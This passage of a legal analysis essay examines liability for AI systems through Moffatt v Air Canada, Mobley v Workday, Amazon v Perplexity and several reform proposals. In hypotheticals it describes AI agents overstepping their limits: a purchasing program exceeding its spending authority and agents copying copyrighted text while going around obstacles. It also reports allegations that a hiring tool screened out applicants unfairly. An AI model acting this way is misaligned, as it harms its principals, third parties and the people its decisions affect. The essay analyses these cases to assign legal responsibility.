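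However, a claim for negligent misrepresentation would probably not have saved Pintarich most of his money. Compensation usually aims to put people in the position they would have been in without the misleading statement. If the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare before flying. If the tax office's letter had been accurate, Pintarich would have learned that he still owed about A$335,000 in interest. He might have recovered the cost of borrowing money in reliance on the letter, but not the interest he owed the tax office. Courts are also more reluctant to impose a duty of care on a public authority exercising a statutory power than on a business selling a ticket.

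### More than a hundred rejections

Air Canada used its chatbot to deal with its own customers. Workday, a California company, supplies software that many employers use to handle job applications, so one fault could affect the same applicant repeatedly.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and years of experience in finance and technical support. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screen applicants through Workday, and that all of them rejected him. One of the jobs was much like the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He sent another application at 12.55 one morning and received the rejection at 1.50.

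Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. He alleges that its tools learned from biased data and disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. U.S. job discrimination laws mainly bind employers, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions.

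Lin contrasted Workday with two other software suppliers. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent. The same is true of an email provider whose service the employer uses to send rejections. Neither product helps choose whom to reject. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, and so did more than apply an employer's criteria.

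The agent in this analysis is Workday, the company. The order sometimes refers to delegating work to software, and to an "automated agent", but the program is not a defendant and has no legal duty to Mobley. How the program works matters because it shows what the employers delegated to Workday. A vendor therefore faces more legal risk the more judgement its product replaces.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor sells a tool it knows will screen out every graduate of a historically Black college, and that the employers who buy it do not know. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be.

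Lin's ruling closes that gap only if someone can prove what the vendor intended. She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Under the appeal court's case law, Workday's knowledge of the effects was not enough. She allowed him to bring the claims again if evidence of intent emerged.

His federal disparate impact claims went ahead because they require only that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. But under the main statute on race and sex discrimination, a claimant who proves disparate impact can receive back pay and court orders, but not punitive damages.

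Like Workday, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions. The EU's top court looked at how heavily banks relied on SCHUFA's score, while Lin looked at the function that employers had handed over. Her approach is easier for a claimant to use at the start of a case, because the vendor's marketing can show what its software is for. Workday offered on its website to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". But Lin was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so she assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and he still has to prove them.

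### Who did the software score?

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for an age discrimination case to proceed as a collective action, a lawsuit that other people can choose to join. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* says it covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's system and were allegedly denied a recommendation. Workday stressed the differences between these applicants, but Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that Lin thought they were "alike in the central way that matters", because the software's sorting and ranking amounted to a unified policy.

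A few weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case. The order did not repeal the statutes, so private claimants can still bring disparate impact claims, but they have to gather the evidence without the government's help.

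In January 2026 Workday also argued against the age claim on the ground that the age statute protects only employees, not job applicants, against disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin had already rejected it in 2024, and the claim was still pending in November 2026.

In June 2026, Lin extended the case by allowing claims under California's discrimination statute, even for people who lived and applied for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from California. Workday argued that it could not be liable under that statute if its customer was not. But according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Lin held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. A vendor therefore cannot avoid California law simply by selling to employers elsewhere.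 One claimant may also argue that the software inferred her history of asthma and cancer from gaps in her employment and patterns of medical leave.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to end the collective action, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence that the software scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

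The first argument is serious, because a tool that nobody switched on cannot have harmed anyone. The comparison between employers is much weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 people over 40 apply to employers that do not use the feature, and 100 get interviews. Another 1,000 with the same qualifications apply to employers that do use it, and 60 get interviews. Most people in both groups would report being rejected or hearing nothing, even though the software prevented 40 people from getting an interview. Detecting this effect would require comparing success rates by age.

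Those rates are hard to obtain. Workday says that the data the claimants received do not include applicants' ages and that their expert did not analyse age. The claimants also lack Workday's own bias-testing data. In May 2026 another judge ruled that the company could withhold the data as privileged because its lawyers had curated them and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Privilege encourages companies to test candidly for bias, but it can also keep the best evidence of bias from the people who need it.

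Lin is due to hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the members of the collective would have to sue individually. Few could afford to, because each claim for one lost job would require a statistical study of software used by hundreds of employers. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

### Why a program cannot be an agent in law

Technology companies call a system that buys, books or negotiates for its user an "agent". In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Companies can be agents because they are legal persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

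The distinction matters because agency law gives the agent duties. Suppose a restaurant chain tells its human buyer to spend no more than €10,000, and the buyer signs a contract for €50,000. The chain is bound by the contract if it led the supplier to believe that the buyer had enough authority. Otherwise, the supplier can usually claim against the buyer for promising authority the buyer lacked. The chain can also sue or dismiss a buyer who took a bribe from the supplier.

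If the buyer is software, both claims disappear, because the program has not agreed to be loyal and has no money to pay for a mistake. If a court treats the program purely as a tool, the chain bears the whole €50,000, because a tool has no authority that it could exceed. That seems harsh if the supplier had seen the limit in the system's messages. A court could protect the chain by asking what the supplier reasonably believed the chain had approved, which doesn't require treating the program as a person.

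### Whose permission a shopping agent needs

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that the assistant entered these accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

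The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) is the first from a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, not a software tool, and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

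This reading does not by itself clear Perplexity, since a company is also a person in law, but the way its product worked helped its case. According to the court's description, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity therefore received information about Amazon's pages and directed the assistant, but the judges did not think the company had entered Amazon's computers.

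The same shopping task might produce a different result if the browser ran on Perplexity's computers. Those computers would then connect to Amazon, making it harder to say that only the user had gained access. The judges also noted that the assistant could not operate "wholly independently" of its user's direction. That description would be harder to apply to a system that shops for weeks on a general instruction to keep the house supplied.

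Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the August ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Perplexity's assistant can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for users while the case proceeds in the lower court.

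For now, an agent that works this way needs its user's permission, but its maker probably does not break the federal statute by acting without Amazon's permission. The ruling does not give agents a general right to enter websites. EFF, a digital rights group that welcomed the ruling, notes that Amazon may have other viable claims. Amazon could also try to enforce its terms against its customers or close their accounts.

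The result is convenient for Perplexity but may be risky for users. If the user is the one accessing the site, the website could accuse the user of exceeding its permission, even though the user does not control how the assistant navigates and may not know that the site forbids it.

Under *Mobley*, Workday may be liable for what its software does, while under *Amazon*, Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's site through its own software. The results differ because employment law extends liability to a company that performs an employer's function, while liability under the computer fraud statute depends on who entered a computer. Neither court treated the software as the responsible party, so each had to find a person or company whose conduct fitted the words of the statute.

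### Liability without a guilty mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a firm should not owe the public less care when it replaces an employee with a program. They use "agents" loosely and accept that the people and companies behind the software are responsible. If liability depends on intention, a firm could escape it by giving a task to a program that has none. They would therefore hold firms to objective standards. A court might ask whether the firm took reasonable care, make it liable without fault, or presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of what the software did.

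*Moffatt* shows how well holding a firm responsible for its software can work. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim a discount after travelling, but the airline's rules said otherwise. If an employee had said the same thing, it would have been a careless statement. Moffatt did not have to show what the chatbot "meant" or how it produced its answer.

The proposal would change more in Mobley's case. His disparate impact claims don't require proof of intent, but Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination partly because knowing about an effect is not the same as wanting it. If courts presumed that a vendor intends the foreseeable effects of its tools, those claims might have survived. The presumption would help claimants in Lin's hypothetical case, but it would also treat a vendor that tested for bias, found some and was working to reduce it much like one that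 set out to exclude Black applicants. A duty to take reasonable care over known bias would distinguish better between the two vendors.

The comparison with a human employee also becomes less useful as software takes on work that no employee could do. A recruiter might read 50 applications in a day, while a program can rank 50,000 and apply the same subtle bias to all of them. A firm taking reasonable care should therefore test the program statistically for bias, even though nobody would expect it to test a single recruiter that way.

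Criminal law is a harder case. In the Law Commission's example of an AI system that misleads investors, the offence requires knowledge or recklessness, so a person who was merely careless could not be convicted of it. Making carelessness enough for a conviction would change that, but people could then go to prison for failing to foresee what a system would learn. A legislature could instead create a separate corporate offence of failing to take reasonable precautions, punishable by a fine.

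Some legislatures have restricted defences that blame AI. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut has had a narrower rule since 1 October, under which employers cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

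The California rule would defeat the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada, though he rejected it without needing a statute. Under the rule, a defendant can still contest liability by arguing that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was at fault. The last two arguments matter when several companies build a system together. For example, a hospital could still blame the supplier of its diagnostic software, though not the software's autonomy.

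The EU has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a product must prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Blycha and colleagues point out that a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer therefore does not automatically escape liability for a fault that the system learned later.

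The directive also addresses the problem of proof that has slowed the Workday case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

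But these rights cover only certain losses. An individual can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. An unwanted air fare or a lost job does not qualify, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt and would not help Mobley. It also generally does not make a firm liable for software it merely uses, unless the firm has substantially modified that software. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but abandoned it in 2025. People who lose money because of a firm's automated advice or refusals still depend mostly on national law.

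### Tracing fault through records

Where the law does require fault, someone has to identify the human choice that led to the harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents to collect material, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted text. The user asked for nothing unlawful, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

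Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a court should treat how the system pursues goals as evidence of intent, how it predicts results as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of care. The court would then work out how the developer, the firm that adapted the model, the deployer and the user each contributed, and divide responsibility among them.

The safety features are the most useful of these. Design documents and logs can prove whether the developer limited what the agents could copy and whether the deployer switched those limits off, and both are human choices. The way a system pursues its goals is much weaker evidence of what any human intended, because a model may have learned to go around obstacles without its developers wanting or knowing it. A court that inferred their intent from the model's behaviour would in effect be presuming it.

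*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) argues that developers decide how independently a system can act when they choose how much memory it has, how far ahead it plans, and which tools it can use. Chiappetta and Mahari propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, initiative, persistence and coherence, and increasing human supervision as the average rises. In their example, a system that drafts contracts and revises them on its own initiative might average 3.0, in which case a lawyer should approve important clauses.

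The scale is untested, and an average can hide a dangerous combination. A system that scored 4 each for initiative and persistence, 2 each for purpose and coherence, and 0 for foresight would average 2.4. That falls within the second of the four levels above zero, which is suggested as a suitable limit for some uses. But such a system would keep acting on its own initiative without anticipating the consequences, so it would need close supervision. The separate scores would be better evidence than the average because they would show which risk the developer had measured and accepted.

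Any method of this kind works only if claimants can obtain the records. Mobley's lawyers know that Workday tested its tools for bias but cannot see the data. A statute could exclude basic test results from legal privilege while still protecting lawyers' advice about them. Companies might then test less, so the statute would also need to require testing.

### A named person for every agent

Blycha and colleagues propose settling responsibility for an AI agent before anything goes wrong. Each agent would appear in an independent registry that links it to an identified legal person. A machine-readable legal document would set the limits of the agent's authority, software would check these limits when the agent acts, and the responsible person could revoke the authority. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for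 the agent or whether that person validly gave it authority.

Registration would have added little in the Air Canada and Workday cases, because everyone knew which company ran the software. The disputes were about what that company owed and what the claimant could prove. Registration would be more useful to a supplier that receives an order for 10,000 litres of olive oil from an unfamiliar agent. Before shipping anything, the supplier could check whose agent it was and how much it could spend. The agent's principal would benefit too, because a supplier that had seen a €10,000 limit could not reasonably rely on a €50,000 order.

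A criminal who uses an agent for fraud will not register it honestly, so a registry would mainly work by letting businesses refuse unregistered agents. That could also exclude individuals and small firms if registration were expensive. A registry entry also does not show that the person named was at fault. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether the person who deploys an agent should be liable without fault, and warn that such liability could discourage firms from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. But if nobody can insure an agent at a reasonable price, that may be a good reason not to deploy it yet.

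### Making the machine liable

The most radical proposal is to make an AI system a legal person like a company, so that it could own property, make contracts and be sued. When the system did something that no human planned, the law would treat the system itself as the one that acted.

If Air Canada's chatbot had been a separate legal person, Moffatt might have won a judgment against a defendant with no money, and the airline would have kept the fare and the savings from employing fewer staff. Companies already create similar problems by putting risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets, and a firm could create an AI system more cheaply than a subsidiary. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI systems legal personality.

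A law could require each AI system to have a fund or insurance. Mukherjee and Chang describe a precedent in Roman law, under which slaves were not legal persons but could trade with a fund from their master. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but his liability for other dealings connected with the fund was generally limited to its value.

Under this arrangement, a supplier could recover the whole price of an order that the restaurant chain had specifically told its agent to place, but only up to the value of the fund if the agent had acted unexpectedly. Suppliers could check the size of the fund before trading and ask for more security. Moffatt could not have done that while booking a flight to a funeral, and someone injured by an agent would never have chosen to deal with it. A limit on liability might therefore be acceptable between businesses that agree to it,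 but it would make other people bear losses from a system that someone else profits from. The Roman arrangement also worked without treating the slave as a legal person, so a legislature could require a fund for AI agents while leaving their owners as the only defendants.
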